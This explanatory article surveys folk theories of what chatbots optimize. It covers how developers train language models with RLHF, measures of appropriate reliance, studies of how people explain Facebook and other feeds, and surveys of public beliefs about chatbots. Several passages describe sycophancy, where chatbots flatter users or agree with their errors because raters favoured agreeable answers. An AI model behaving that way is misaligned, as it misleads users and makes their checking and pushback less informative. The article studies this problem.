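# Folk theories of what chatbots optimize and their effect on appropriate reliance

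## What folk theories, training objectives and appropriate reliance are

A folk theory of a chatbot is an informal explanation that a person uses to make sense of the chatbot and decide how to act towards it. Most people who use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have never studied how companies build them, so they form their own explanations. Some think that a chatbot looks up facts. Others think that it tries to please them, keep them talking or make money for its owner. An explanation that appeals to what training rewarded, or to what the company gains, is an incentive-based theory. Researchers in human-computer interaction first examined folk theories of social media feeds and have since turned to chatbots.

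Folk theories matter largely because they can affect which answers users act on. A chatbot can give a wrong answer as fluently and confidently as a right one, so users have to decide which to trust. Someone who believes that a chatbot flatters its users might examine its praise more carefully, or might trust everything it writes a little less, including answers that contain no praise.

### Folk theories, mental models and expert accounts

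In an early study of folk theories, Kempton (1986) described two ways people explain how their home thermostat works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat switches the furnace on and off to hold the room at a set temperature. In the valve theory, it works like a tap, so a higher setting makes the heat flow faster. Kempton estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans held the valve theory. This theory contradicts engineering knowledge, but he concluded that it may still work very well in everyday use.

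Kempton (2012) explained in *Two theories of home heat control* that the "folk" in "folk theory" means that a social group shares the theory and that its members learned it from everyday experience or from each other. "Theory" means that it covers many similar situations, allows predictions and guides behavior. Kempton contrasted folk theories with institutionalized ones, which specialists use and learn from scientific literature or controlled experiments. In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) add that usefulness matters more than correctness, so a theory is good enough for a user if it helps them reach a goal. They also note, from cognitive science, that folk theories are often fragmentary and not very consistent. For example, one person can believe both that a chatbot looks up facts and that it says whatever will please the user.

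A mental model is similar to a folk theory. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, describe it as an internal representation that a person can use to answer what-if questions, such as what will happen to the milk if they turn a dial in the refrigerator. It doesn't have to match how the system works, as long as its predictions are correct. Folk theories are looser and broader, and include beliefs about the motives of the people who built the system. Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues (2020), in *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube*, found such beliefs in 18 interviews and made company policy a separate category. They avoided the term "mental model", partly because too little is publicly known about YouTube's system to check a viewer's model against it.

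That breadth makes folk theories harder to score. A researcher can score a mental model by counting correct predictions, but a belief about motives can be true without predicting anything about the next answer. For example, the belief that "the company wants my money" is compatible with both a right answer and a wrong one.

Experts can hold folk theories too. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, uses "folk" to describe the manner of an explanation, not the sophistication of the speaker. Slogans such as "stochastic parrots" began as arguments of limited scope and became folk theories when people repeated them as complete accounts of what the systems are. This differs slightly from Kempton's contrast, which depended on who uses a theory and where they learned it. Lin's version probably suits chatbots better, since an engineer who knows the training procedure in detail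 can still say that the model "just wants to be liked". When the same engineer gives an expert account, she names the parts of the system and explains how each affects the output, and colleagues can check each part of her explanation.

### How developers make a chatbot

Today's chatbots run on large language models, which take in text and return a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Lin describes the usual order of training, which starts with pretraining. In this stage, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its error in predicting the next token. They measure the error with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave that token a probability of one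 half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. The calculation has no term for truth, users or money. A model at this stage continues text, so it sometimes follows a question with another question.

The second stage is instruction tuning. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to produce similar responses. It still learns to predict the next token, but the tokens now come from the example responses.

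Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes third. People compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one. From many such choices developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a number, with higher numbers for the kind of answer that people preferred. The chatbot then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and the developers' training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In its common form this step adjusts the chatbot so as to

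maximize: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here x is a user's message, y is the chatbot's answer and r(x, y) is the score of that answer. The chatbot during this stage is π, and π₀ is a frozen copy from the end of the imitation stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ in the probabilities they give to answers, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The goal is to maximize the average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the model that imitated good examples. Without the penalty, training tends to exploit flaws in the reward model and can produce odd text that scores well.

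Developers also get the score r from another language model that grades answers against written criteria, or from a program that checks whether a calculation is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. The formula stays the same, but the source of r matters a good deal for incentive-based theories. If human raters favour answers that agree with them, the reward model will reproduce that preference, whereas a program that checks sums will not.

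Lin stresses that the later stages change the same weights as the first, so the chatbot is not a neutral predictor with a removable filter on top. After training, the weights stay fixed. The chatbot receives no reward during a conversation, though the company may keep the conversation and use it in later training. The company also builds the model into a product with standing instructions (the system prompt), safety filters and often tools such as web search.

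Some popular theories are right about one version of a system and wrong about another. The theory that a chatbot looks up facts is false of a model on its own but can be true of a product that runs a search before it answers. Calling a chatbot "just autocomplete" describes the mechanism accurately but misleads people about what the product can do. Lin gives the example of a language model that scored 0.83 on a genomics test after its builders connected it to gene databases, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

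### Four meanings of "optimize"

When people say a chatbot "optimizes for" something, they may mean the training objective, the reward signal, the finished model's dispositions or the company's business aim. People arguing about chatbots often shift from one of these meanings to another.

The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, and the reward signal is the score r that a particular answer receives. In pretraining, the objective is the prediction error, and there is no reward signal. In reinforcement learning, the objective is the whole formula above, which combines the average of many rewards with the penalty for drift. The reward signal is a stand-in for the helpful and honest answers developers may hope for, because raters record only which of two answers they preferred.

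Dispositions are what the trained model tends to do, including with messages unlike any in its training. Training strengthens whatever habits happen to raise the score, and those habits may not exactly match what the score rewards. A model that scored well by giving answers people liked may have acquired only a habit of agreeing, without anything like a goal of being liked, and it may agree even where no rater would have rewarded it.

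The business aim is what the company hopes to gain, such as subscriptions, advertising income or a good reputation. It affects users through people's decisions about which ratings to buy, which version to release and what to write in the system prompt. Some of this influence does not involve training. Lin describes how the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 avoids politically sensitive topics partly because of its weights and partly because the official app runs filters that interrupt or overwrite its answers. A user who sees a refusal in the app cannot tell which of the two produced it.

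Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to judge her plan for a café, and it praises the plan warmly. She concludes, "It praises me because it gets rewarded when I renew my subscription." The company does depend on subscriptions, and the model does praise plans too readily, but its reward signal came from hired raters who compared pairs of answers and slightly preferred the encouraging ones. She is right about the company's business aim and the model's disposition but wrong about the reward signal, because her renewals were never part of it.

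Her mistake would lead to predictable errors. On her theory, a free chatbot from a university should not flatter, and a paid one should flatter mainly when a sale is at stake. But if the praise comes from raters' preferences, a free chatbot trained on similar ratings will flatter too, and either one may agree with her when she gets the date of a battle wrong. Her suspicion of praise for her café would not prepare her for that. Her theory might be closer to the truth for another company's chatbot, since a developer can choose to build a reward signal from users' own clicks and ratings. Even with a fully correct theory, she would not know from it whether the café is a good idea.

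*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behavior, found that people's explanations of that behavior affected whether they blamed the model, its designers or themselves.

### Trust, reliance, influence and verification

In an influential 2004 article on automation, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) adopts this definition and shows how trust can differ from reliance, which is an action. A client may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option. Another may trust the adviser in general but turn down one recommendation.

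Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on systems to save time or effort. Questionnaires about trust therefore only weakly predict what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated willingness to rely on an AI system explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

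Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts code with security holes despite having the expertise to act differently. Under-reliance means rejecting a right answer, which people may do because they are overconfident in themselves or remember a system's past errors.

Influence is the change that a conversation makes to a person's beliefs or choices, whatever the person thinks of the chatbot. For numerical questions, a common measure is the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves from their first guess towards the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) used it in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* for guesses about the number of beans in a jar. A person who first guesses 300, reads advice of 500 and settles on 400 has a weight of advice of (400 − 300) / (500 − 300), or 0.5, even if they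 sincerely say that chatbots can't be trusted.

Verification means checking an answer against something other than the chatbot's own assurance, such as a source, a calculation or a knowledgeable friend. Other oversight behaviors include asking follow-up questions, pushing back and declining to use the chatbot. A user can both verify an answer and rely on it, by checking it before acting on it.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when the user is wrong. It makes some forms of oversight less informative. If a chatbot changes its answer whenever a user objects, the change is poor evidence that the first answer was wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that sycophantic answers reinforce what users already believe and discourage them from evaluating the output critically.

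### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. The simplest measure counts how often a person does either. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call this the traditional view. They reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behavior, and 10 took this view.

To illustrate the count, suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A user accepts 60 of the 70 right answers and 20 of the 30 wrong ones. The user then either reads a general warning that chatbots make mistakes or takes a lesson on which kinds of answer to doubt. Discrimination, in the last column, is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones.

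| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Appropriate decisions (of 100) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 20 | 70 | 19 points |
| After the general warning | 45 | 15 | 60 | 14 points |
| After the lesson | 60 | 8 | 82 | 59 points |

At the start, the user accepts 60 right answers and rejects 10 wrong ones, which makes 70 appropriate decisions. The warning reduces over-reliance from 20 cases to 15 but raises under-reliance from 10 to 25, so it prevents 5 errors and causes 15. The lesson prevents 12 cases of over-reliance without causing any new errors. The user accepts 80 answers at the start, 60 after the warning and 68 after the lesson. A study that recorded only acceptance, or only over-reliance, would therefore make both interventions look like improvements, even though the warning increases total errors.

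A correct level of trust is not enough for appropriate reliance. Lee and See held that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should match what the system can do; trust beyond that is over-trust, and trust short of it is distrust. Suppose a user knows that a chatbot is right 70% of the time and accepts 70% of its answers at random. Out of 100 answers, the user on average accepts 49 right ones and 21 wrong ones, and rejects 9 wrong ones. That makes 58 appropriate decisions, compared with 70 if the user had accepted every answer.

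The count also has a weakness: when a chatbot is mostly right, users can raise their count by accepting more of its advice, whether right or wrong. If the user in the example went from 60 and 20 acceptances to 66 and 24, appropriate decisions would rise from 70 to 72 while discrimination fell from 19 points to 14. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real data. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, although participants overrode wrong advice no more often. Studies that claim a theory or a lesson improves reliance therefore need to report both the count and discrimination.

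Schemmer and colleagues object to the plain count on other grounds. A person who ends up agreeing with a right answer may have held it all along, and then the chatbot changed nothing. They ask participants to answer first, show them the advice and let them revise. Two ratios follow:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong first answer to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

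relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Suppose the questions in the example are yes-or-no and the user's first answer was always the opposite of the chatbot's, so that the user alone would have got 30 right. Relative AI reliance is 0.86 at first, 0.64 after the warning and 0.86 after the lesson. Relative self-reliance is 0.33 at first, 0.50 after the warning and 0.73 after the lesson. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Only the user who took the lesson meets that standard, with 82 right against the chatbot's 70.

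Bo and colleagues combine the two ratios into one number by dividing the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. A result of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often. In the example, the number starts at 1.29 and stays there after the warning, because the warning cut both kinds of acceptance by a quarter. It rises to 3.21 after the lesson. A single number like this can miss a loss of ten good decisions.

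In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare a person's payoff with that of an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the same information. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from accepting advice too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from accepting it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, they calculate how well the rational decision-maker would do if forced to accept advice as often as the person did.

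The same calculation works for the yes-or-no version of the example if we generously assume that the information is good enough for a perfect score of 100. At the start, the user accepts 80 answers. At least 10 of these must be wrong, so the best possible score is 90. The user scored 70, losing 10 points to reliance loss and 20 to discrimination loss. After the warning, the user accepts 60 answers and scores 60, while the best possible score is still 90. Reliance loss is still 10, because the user now accepts ten too few answers instead of ten too many, but discrimination loss has grown to 30. After the lesson, reliance loss is 2 and discrimination loss is 16.

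Separating over-reliance from poor discrimination can change the diagnosis of a study. The original researchers had blamed over-reliance in an experiment with law-school admission questions, but Guo and colleagues reanalyzed it and found that most of the loss came from poor discrimination. Telling participants to trust the AI less would have addressed the smaller source of loss.

The refined measures, however, are less suited to research on sycophancy. Schemmer and colleagues, Bo and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues all exclude cases in which the advice matches the person's first answer, because nobody can then tell whether the person relied on it. Sycophancy does its harm in these cases, when the user starts out wrong, the chatbot agrees, and the user stays wrong. According to Raees and Papangelis, this sequence counts as over-reliance under the traditional view but is excluded under the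 approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The plain count, or a measure of how the user's belief changed, is therefore better for studying sycophantic answers.

All of these measures work only if an answer is right or wrong. Personal and moral questions, which people also bring to chatbots, may have no single correct answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes. Researchers can still measure how much the advice influenced someone and whether the person sought a second opinion, but they can't count how often people were right or wrong to accept it.

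## Studies of how people explain social media feeds

Facebook's News Feed uses an algorithm to select which of their friends' posts each user sees. Before researchers could ask how people explain this selection, they had to find out whether people knew about it. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to roughly match the US population in gender, age, race and socioeconomic status. They asked each participant to imagine that a friend had shared a public story and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five of the 40 believed that it would. These 25 did not know that Facebook hid any posts, and when they missed a friend's post they blamed themselves for scrolling too quickly or visiting too rarely.

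Most of the 15 who did know had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that they saw some friends much more than others, and seven had reasoned that there was too much material for Facebook to show it all. Only three had heard about the filter from other people or the news. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference to awareness. However, all 15 posted stories and had adjusted at least one feed setting. They included all seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group, and Facebook shows such managers how many people each post reaches. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people have to engage actively with a feed to discover the algorithm, and that seeing it every day isn't enough. Awareness could also lead to engagement, since someone who already knows about a filter has a reason to look for its settings.

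### What changed when users saw the filter

The researchers then used their tool, FeedVis, to show each participant two columns, one with everything their friends had posted recently and one with only the posts Facebook had displayed. Many participants who had not known about the filter were shocked by the length of the first column. Eleven of them discovered they had misjudged friends. Some had assumed that a friend never posted or had left Facebook, and one had concluded from a friend's silence that the two of them weren't close.

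FeedVis also let participants rearrange the results. On average they moved 43% of their friends to a different level of visibility, but only 17% of the stories they looked at. Many of the hidden stories were birthday wishes and comments between other people. By the end of the session, 21 of the 40 participants had come to appreciate the filter.

Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up email. Of these, 25 said they now used Facebook differently, and 21 said they were trying to influence what they saw, for example by sorting posts by date or being choosier about what they "liked". Satisfaction was the same or higher for 24 and lower for six. One woman had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. These results are self-reported, and the study had no control group. It also did not test whether the new tactics worked, so participants may have gained less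 control than they thought.

### The theories users held

Eslami and colleagues had asked participants to think aloud while they explored FeedVis, and reported the resulting theories in a second paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016). The paper identified ten folk theories, which Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* illustrated with quotations from participants.

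| Theory | What its holders believed |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The more you interact with a friend, the more you see of them |
| Global popularity | Posts with more likes and comments reach more people |
| Format | Text, photos and videos reach audiences of different sizes |
| Narcissus | You see more from people who are like you |
| Original content | Your own photo travels further than one you reshare |
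| Control panel | Your settings and the posts you hide shape the feed |
| Loud and quiet friends | People who post constantly crowd out the rest |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook is all-seeing and knows, for example, your politics |
| Fresh blood | New friends appear more often |
| Randomness | Facebook picks some posts by chance |

The FeedVis interface had seams, a design term for visible hints about how an automated process works. Participants who used it quickly developed theories and made plans based on them. But when the researchers asked them to change what appeared in their feeds, they used only the personal engagement and control panel theories. Both theories involve actions a user can take, such as liking a post or changing a setting. A user who thinks Facebook chooses posts at random has no such action to try. Eight of the 40 participants could not think of any way to influence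 their feeds.

The interviews took place in a laboratory with a tool designed to provoke explanations, so participants may have invented some theories on the spot. Emilee Rader and Rebecca Gray prompted people less in their 2015 study. They asked survey respondents whether their News Feed showed every post by their friends and analyzed the written answers. According to DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) in *Algorithms ruin everything*, Rader and Gray also found specific causal theories, such as that Facebook tries to provide relevant or popular posts.

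### Where theories come from

The 2018 interview study by DeVito and colleagues gives the most detailed account of how folk theories form. The 28 participants were 19 to 25 years old and talked about Facebook, Instagram or Twitter. Interviewers made a card for each factor a participant mentioned and asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the platform determines who sees a post. They then offered cards with factors from earlier research and saw how readily participants revised their theories.

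Nearly all participants (89%) drew on their own experience of the platform, some of which was close to an experiment. A student who had recently moved from India noticed that Instagram's search results seemed to depend on hashtags, added hashtags to their own photos and got more attention from the friends they wanted to reach. The student concluded that hashtags drive distribution on Instagram. This doesn't follow, because the photos might have become more popular for other reasons, but the conclusion served the student's purpose.

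People also form theories when something in their feed surprises them. An exchange student from Singapore who was living in the United States saw no more posts from friends there than from friends at home, and ruled out location as a factor. Bucher (2016) begins with Jessa, who saw a mattress advertisement in her own Facebook feed after her boyfriend had been looking at mattresses on Amazon. Other people infer how the feed works from its interface. One of DeVito's participants had seen a button for hiding similar content and reasoned that Facebook must analyze what posts are about.

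Half of the participants combined their own observations with what they had heard from friends or read in the media. One had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected the feed, and felt sure of it once her boyfriend, who had got the idea from a Reddit post, said so. Her two sources were less independent than they may have seemed, since a Reddit user could easily have made the same observation she had.

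Press coverage can lead people to form theories about a system that nobody has used. In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported, wrongly, that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with one ranked by relevance. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz collected 102,827 English-language tweets from the protest that followed under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. They and their assistants classified 10,050 by hand and trained software to classify the rest. Most complaints were that the change violated expectations of what Twitter should be. Most of the theories were vague and treated "the algorithm" as an outside force that would change things. People with a more specific theory tended to have a more specific complaint. The tweets don't show whether the theory or the complaint came first, and people who tweet under a protest hashtag are not typical users.

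People also form folk theories by analogy. The page managers in Eslami's study had seen statistics showing that their page's posts reached only some followers, and inferred that the same was true of their personal posts. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds from 3,375 people. In two further studies with more than 1,500 people each, they grouped the metaphors statistically into underlying theories. This method reaches far more people than interviews can, but a metaphor given on request may not guide what the person does.

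People usually combine several of these sources. In the 2018 interviews, 61% of participants readily changed their theories when they saw the new cards, including one who had first presented his theory as fact. Another 29% resisted the new cards or used them only where they fitted their existing theories. People with rigid theories mostly relied on what they had seen themselves on the platform. This is a little worrying because a feed responds to its user's behavior. A person who believes that only likes matter, and so likes certain friends' posts, will probably see more of those friends' posts and take this as proof of the theory.

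Theories also go out of date when platforms change. In *Presenting the Self on Unstable Ground*, DeVito (2020) followed 25 LGBTQ+ users of social platforms, for whom a post that reached the wrong relatives could have serious consequences. Some knew only that an algorithm existed and had effects. Others explained it by a single factor, such as what a reader had viewed before, and those with the most sophisticated theories combined several factors and sometimes ranked them. How users responded to a change in the platform depended on how complex their theories were and on what DeVito calls the platform's "spirit", roughly the values and goals they believed were behind it.

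### Theories about engagement and money

None of the ten theories in the table centers on what Facebook earns. The engagement and popularity theories describe which signals the algorithm uses, such as clicks and comments, but not why the company chose them. In *Uncovering Algorithms*, Matias reports a talk by Christian Sandvig, one of the researchers behind the Facebook studies, who contrasted this with an older case. Robert Crandall, the head of American Airlines, openly defended the airline's reservation system for listing its own flights first, and said that was why the airline built it. Someone who thinks as Crandall did expects a system to be rigged for its owner, but Sandvig said Facebook users expected the algorithm to be fair.

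Other studies did find theories about profit. One participant in DeVito's 2018 interviews thought that Instagram put celebrities and verified accounts at the top because "they're getting money for it". She had no direct evidence, but inferred this from what she saw in her feed and an assumption about the company's goals. She also believed in several factors unrelated to money. In Eslami's study, a participant who felt like a mouse in an experiment accepted this as the price of a free service.

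People put more weight on commercial motives when they complain publicly. *#RIPINSTAGRAM* analyzed 8,645 comments on Instagram's announcement that it would personalize its feed, and found that "prevalence of commercial interests" was one of four main objections. The others were the power of algorithms, users' loss of autonomy and the promotion of mainstream content. Brita Ytre-Arne and Hallvard Moe (2021), in *Folk theories of algorithms*, identified five theories among Norwegians, who saw algorithms as confining, practical, reductive, intangible or exploitative. Nadia Karizat and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, interviewed 15 American TikTok users, who believed that the app suppressed posts connected with marginalized groups, including people of particular races, body sizes or sexual orientations. Some changed how they posted or engaged with other people's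 posts to resist this suppression. Their theory is broader than one about advertising revenue because it concerns whom the platform favors.

People seem to act on a theory when it suggests a way to influence their feed. Those who believed in personal engagement deliberately liked some friends' posts and ignored others. Some who believed in popularity commented on their own posts, and in *Tag Me Maybe* (2015) people reported tagging friends partly to get more control over Facebook's ranking. A belief about money can also suggest a tactic. Eslami and colleagues cite teenagers who added product names to their posts because they thought Facebook favored commercial keywords. But more often, people who believed that a platform served its owner complained, put up with it or left. None of these studies tested whether people had become better at judging the posts they saw.

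### What an explanation changes

Platforms could explain their feeds to users whose own theories are patchy. In *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018) ran an online experiment comparing explanations of what the News Feed does, how it does it, why, and towards what objective. The last two kinds are especially relevant to incentive-based theories because they concern the purpose of the ranking as well as its mechanics.

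Every kind of explanation made participants more aware of how the feed works and helped them decide whether the system was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations did less to help them judge whether the feed's output was correct, or how sensible and consistent its behavior was.

This is probably to be expected, since a user who learns that Facebook ranks posts by predicted interest still doesn't know which posts it left out today, or whether a cousin's wedding photos were among them. To find out, the user needs something like FeedVis, which shows the particular posts. The experiment measured participants' beliefs and judgments about the News Feed, but it didn't test how well they could tell good outputs from bad ones, so it can't show that explanations have no effect on that ability.

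Explanations can also change trust without changing anyone's ability to judge. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 learners in an online course who had graded each other's essays. A statistical procedure adjusted the grades for harsh, lenient and unreliable graders. Kizilcec randomly gave each learner one of three messages. The shortest gave only the grade and said it came from their peers. The middle one also described the adjustment and its purpose. The longest added each peer's grade and showed how the procedure had changed it. Learners then answered four questions about how well they understood the process, how fair it was, how accurate it was and how much they trusted their peers. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

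| Message | Average trust, grade about as expected | Average trust, grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, procedure and individual marks | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Learners who got roughly the grade they expected trusted the system about equally, whichever explanation they read. Disappointed learners trusted it less when they read no description of the grading procedure. Reading one raised their trust to the level of the other learners, but seeing the individual marks lowered it again. Kizilcec suggests that the marks may have confused people or drawn their attention back to the grade. Each of the six groups was small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

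Trust is a poor measure of whether an explanation has helped. The middle message did well on trust, but a learner who deserved a low grade and one whose peers had misjudged a good essay would have read the same description of the procedure, and neither could have told from it whether their grade was deserved. Only the longest message, which lowered trust, contained evidence a learner could check.

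Later work supports the idea that explanations matter most when a system disappoints. *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an online dating site. According to Penn State, users needed a more detailed explanation when the system did worse than they had expected. That seems to conflict with Kizilcec's result for the longest message, but the kind of detail may matter. People may welcome a fuller account of the method and still resent more data about their own bad result.

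In a recent Facebook experiment, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025, *Frictions in News Consumption*) had more success by giving users a simple interface that prompted them to choose their news sources actively. The choice alone made the sources they followed less partisan, and the effect lasted. Combining it with information made those sources substantially more reliable, and neither improvement required users to have a better theory of the ranking algorithm.

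### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

Chatbot users can form theories in the same ways that feed users do. They can try different wordings, notice odd answers, read the news and compare chatbots with search engines or people. They can also make the same kind of mistake as Eslami's participants, who attributed the algorithm's choices to their friends. For example, a person who doesn't know that training can favor agreement may take a chatbot's praise as evidence that their business plan is good.

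A feed ranks posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot writes the answer itself. No order of holiday photos is factually correct, so the nearest thing to an error in a feed is a mismatch with what the user wanted, such as the 17% of stories that Eslami's participants moved. A chatbot's answer about the date of a battle is right or wrong whatever the user wanted. This makes appropriate reliance easier to measure for chatbots, but it also means that a theory can satisfy a chatbot user while leaving them with false beliefs. A user whose theory produces a more agreeable conversation may be worse off, whereas a feed user whose theory brings back a missing friend has achieved their goal.

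A Facebook user can visit a friend's page to see which posts the feed left out, but a chatbot user has to consult an outside source to find out what an answer left out. The habit of training a feed with likes also works poorly with chatbots, because what a user writes affects the next answer but doesn't change the chatbot's weights during the conversation.

Feeds can also mislead people about facts through the posts they select. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with about 1,500 participants, in which simple changes to how an algorithm sampled and ranked posts affected what people came to believe. When posts make factual claims, the contrast with chatbots is therefore one of degree. Feed users can at least see who wrote each post and weigh one writer against another, whereas a chatbot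 usually merges its material into a single answer.

Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are an intermediate case, since they answer questions but mostly carry out short commands. In *Like Having a Really Bad PA*, Ewa Luger and Abigail Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 users and found that their expectations were very different from how the systems operated, including their capabilities and goals. Users soon correct some of those expectations when an assistant sets the wrong alarm or calls the wrong person. They get no such signal when a chatbot gives a fluent but false account of a medical study, and may keep both the false belief and the theory that led them to accept it.

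## Focus groups, forum posts and surveys on what chatbots are trying to do

Seven theories about chatbots come up repeatedly in interviews, forum posts and surveys. Many people hold more than one of them.

| Theory | What its holders believe | Incentive-based? |
|---|---|---|
| Store of facts | The chatbot searches a database or library for the answer | No |
| Script | It returns replies that somebody wrote in advance | No |
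| Word predictor | It works out which words are likely to come next | No |
| People-pleaser | It tells users what they want to hear | Only if the holder traces this to training or profit |
| Attention-holder | It keeps people talking because the company benefits | Yes |
| Seller | It promotes products or gathers data for its owner | Yes |
| Mind | It understands, has opinions and intends things | No |

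A user's people-pleaser theory is incentive-based if she thinks that human raters rewarded agreement or that the company wants her to renew her subscription, but not if she only thinks that the chatbot is friendly. The word-predictor theory is a borderline case, because predicting the next token is the pretraining objective, but the theory leaves out what anyone rewarded or what the company gains.

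### Searching, reciting and predicting

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,301 American adults about AI. They asked what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. According to Punya Mishra's blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026), which analyzes the public dataset, 45% of respondents thought it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 28% said it guesses which words should come next, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person in the background writes each answer.

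If everyone had guessed at random among the four answers, each would have received about 25%. Word prediction received 28%, but some of those people may have been guessing, so the share who think of chatbots as word predictors could be lower. Many more people chose the database answer than guessing can explain.

Experience with chatbots made almost no difference to people's answers. Among regular users, 44% chose the database and 27% chose word prediction. Facebook users who posted and adjusted their settings were more likely to know that the News Feed was filtered, but they could notice when a friend's posts were missing. A chatbot's answer looks the same whether it comes from a database or from word prediction, so frequent use gives people little new evidence about where the answers come from.

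Frequent users and college graduates did do better on a question about how AI systems learn to write. The most accurate answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text, was picked by 39% of respondents. A third thought that programmers wrote rules for writing, and 23% thought that people typed in answers to millions of questions. A person could easily get this question right and the other one wrong by assuming that a chatbot looks things up in the text it has read. The people who picked typed-in answers were partly right, since developers do collect example responses for instruction tuning.

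Mishra worries that people who think chatbots draw their answers from a database will trust them too much, because they expect verified facts. Only 51% of respondents knew that AI "hallucination" means making things up. Another 21% thought it means creating images in the AI's mind, and 18% thought it means that too many questions have overwhelmed the system. Chatbot users did slightly worse than people who never use chatbots (49% against 52%). This question partly tests vocabulary, because someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a book may never have heard the term. The survey also didn't measure whether people who believe in the database accept more wrong answers.

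The survey offered four mechanical explanations and none about pleasing users, holding their attention or selling them things. A respondent who thinks that a chatbot looks up facts and then slants them in a sponsor's favor would have had to choose the database option. The survey therefore can't show how many Americans hold an incentive-based theory.

Interviews show more clearly what people mean when they say a chatbot looks things up. For *Where Information Comes From*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed people in the United States and India who follow the news and use a chatbot at least once a week. Interviewees shared their screens and talked through what they were doing. One in India called chatbots "nothing but a library" of information that humans had stored. Others there thought chatbots collect material from sources such as Google and YouTube to give a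 complete picture. Many Indian interviewees used chatbots to avoid the bias of the mainstream media, although developers train the models largely on text from those media. One American said chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so can't be biased.

Most interviewees in both countries took links as a sign that an answer was accurate, and assumed that the answer faithfully reflected the linked pages. This fits the store-of-facts theory well. A list of documents is good evidence that a chatbot has worked properly if its job is to fetch them, but much weaker evidence if it writes new text that may not match them.

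However, people who hold the store-of-facts theory don't always trust chatbots. One American interviewee pictured the chatbot as drawing on a stock of material but suspected that the mix was lopsided. This person wondered what percentage of an answer came from each source, and wanted an even split between Fox News and CNN. CNTI found nobody else who raised the question. The researchers gave no counts for most other views because they had recruited for variety and couldn't generalize about how common any view was.

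*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to examine how laypeople explain chatbots such as ChatGPT. Participants' theories covered where a chatbot gets its knowledge and how it processes that knowledge, what characteristics the chatbot has, and what users expect from it. Participants built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from trying chatbots, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects.

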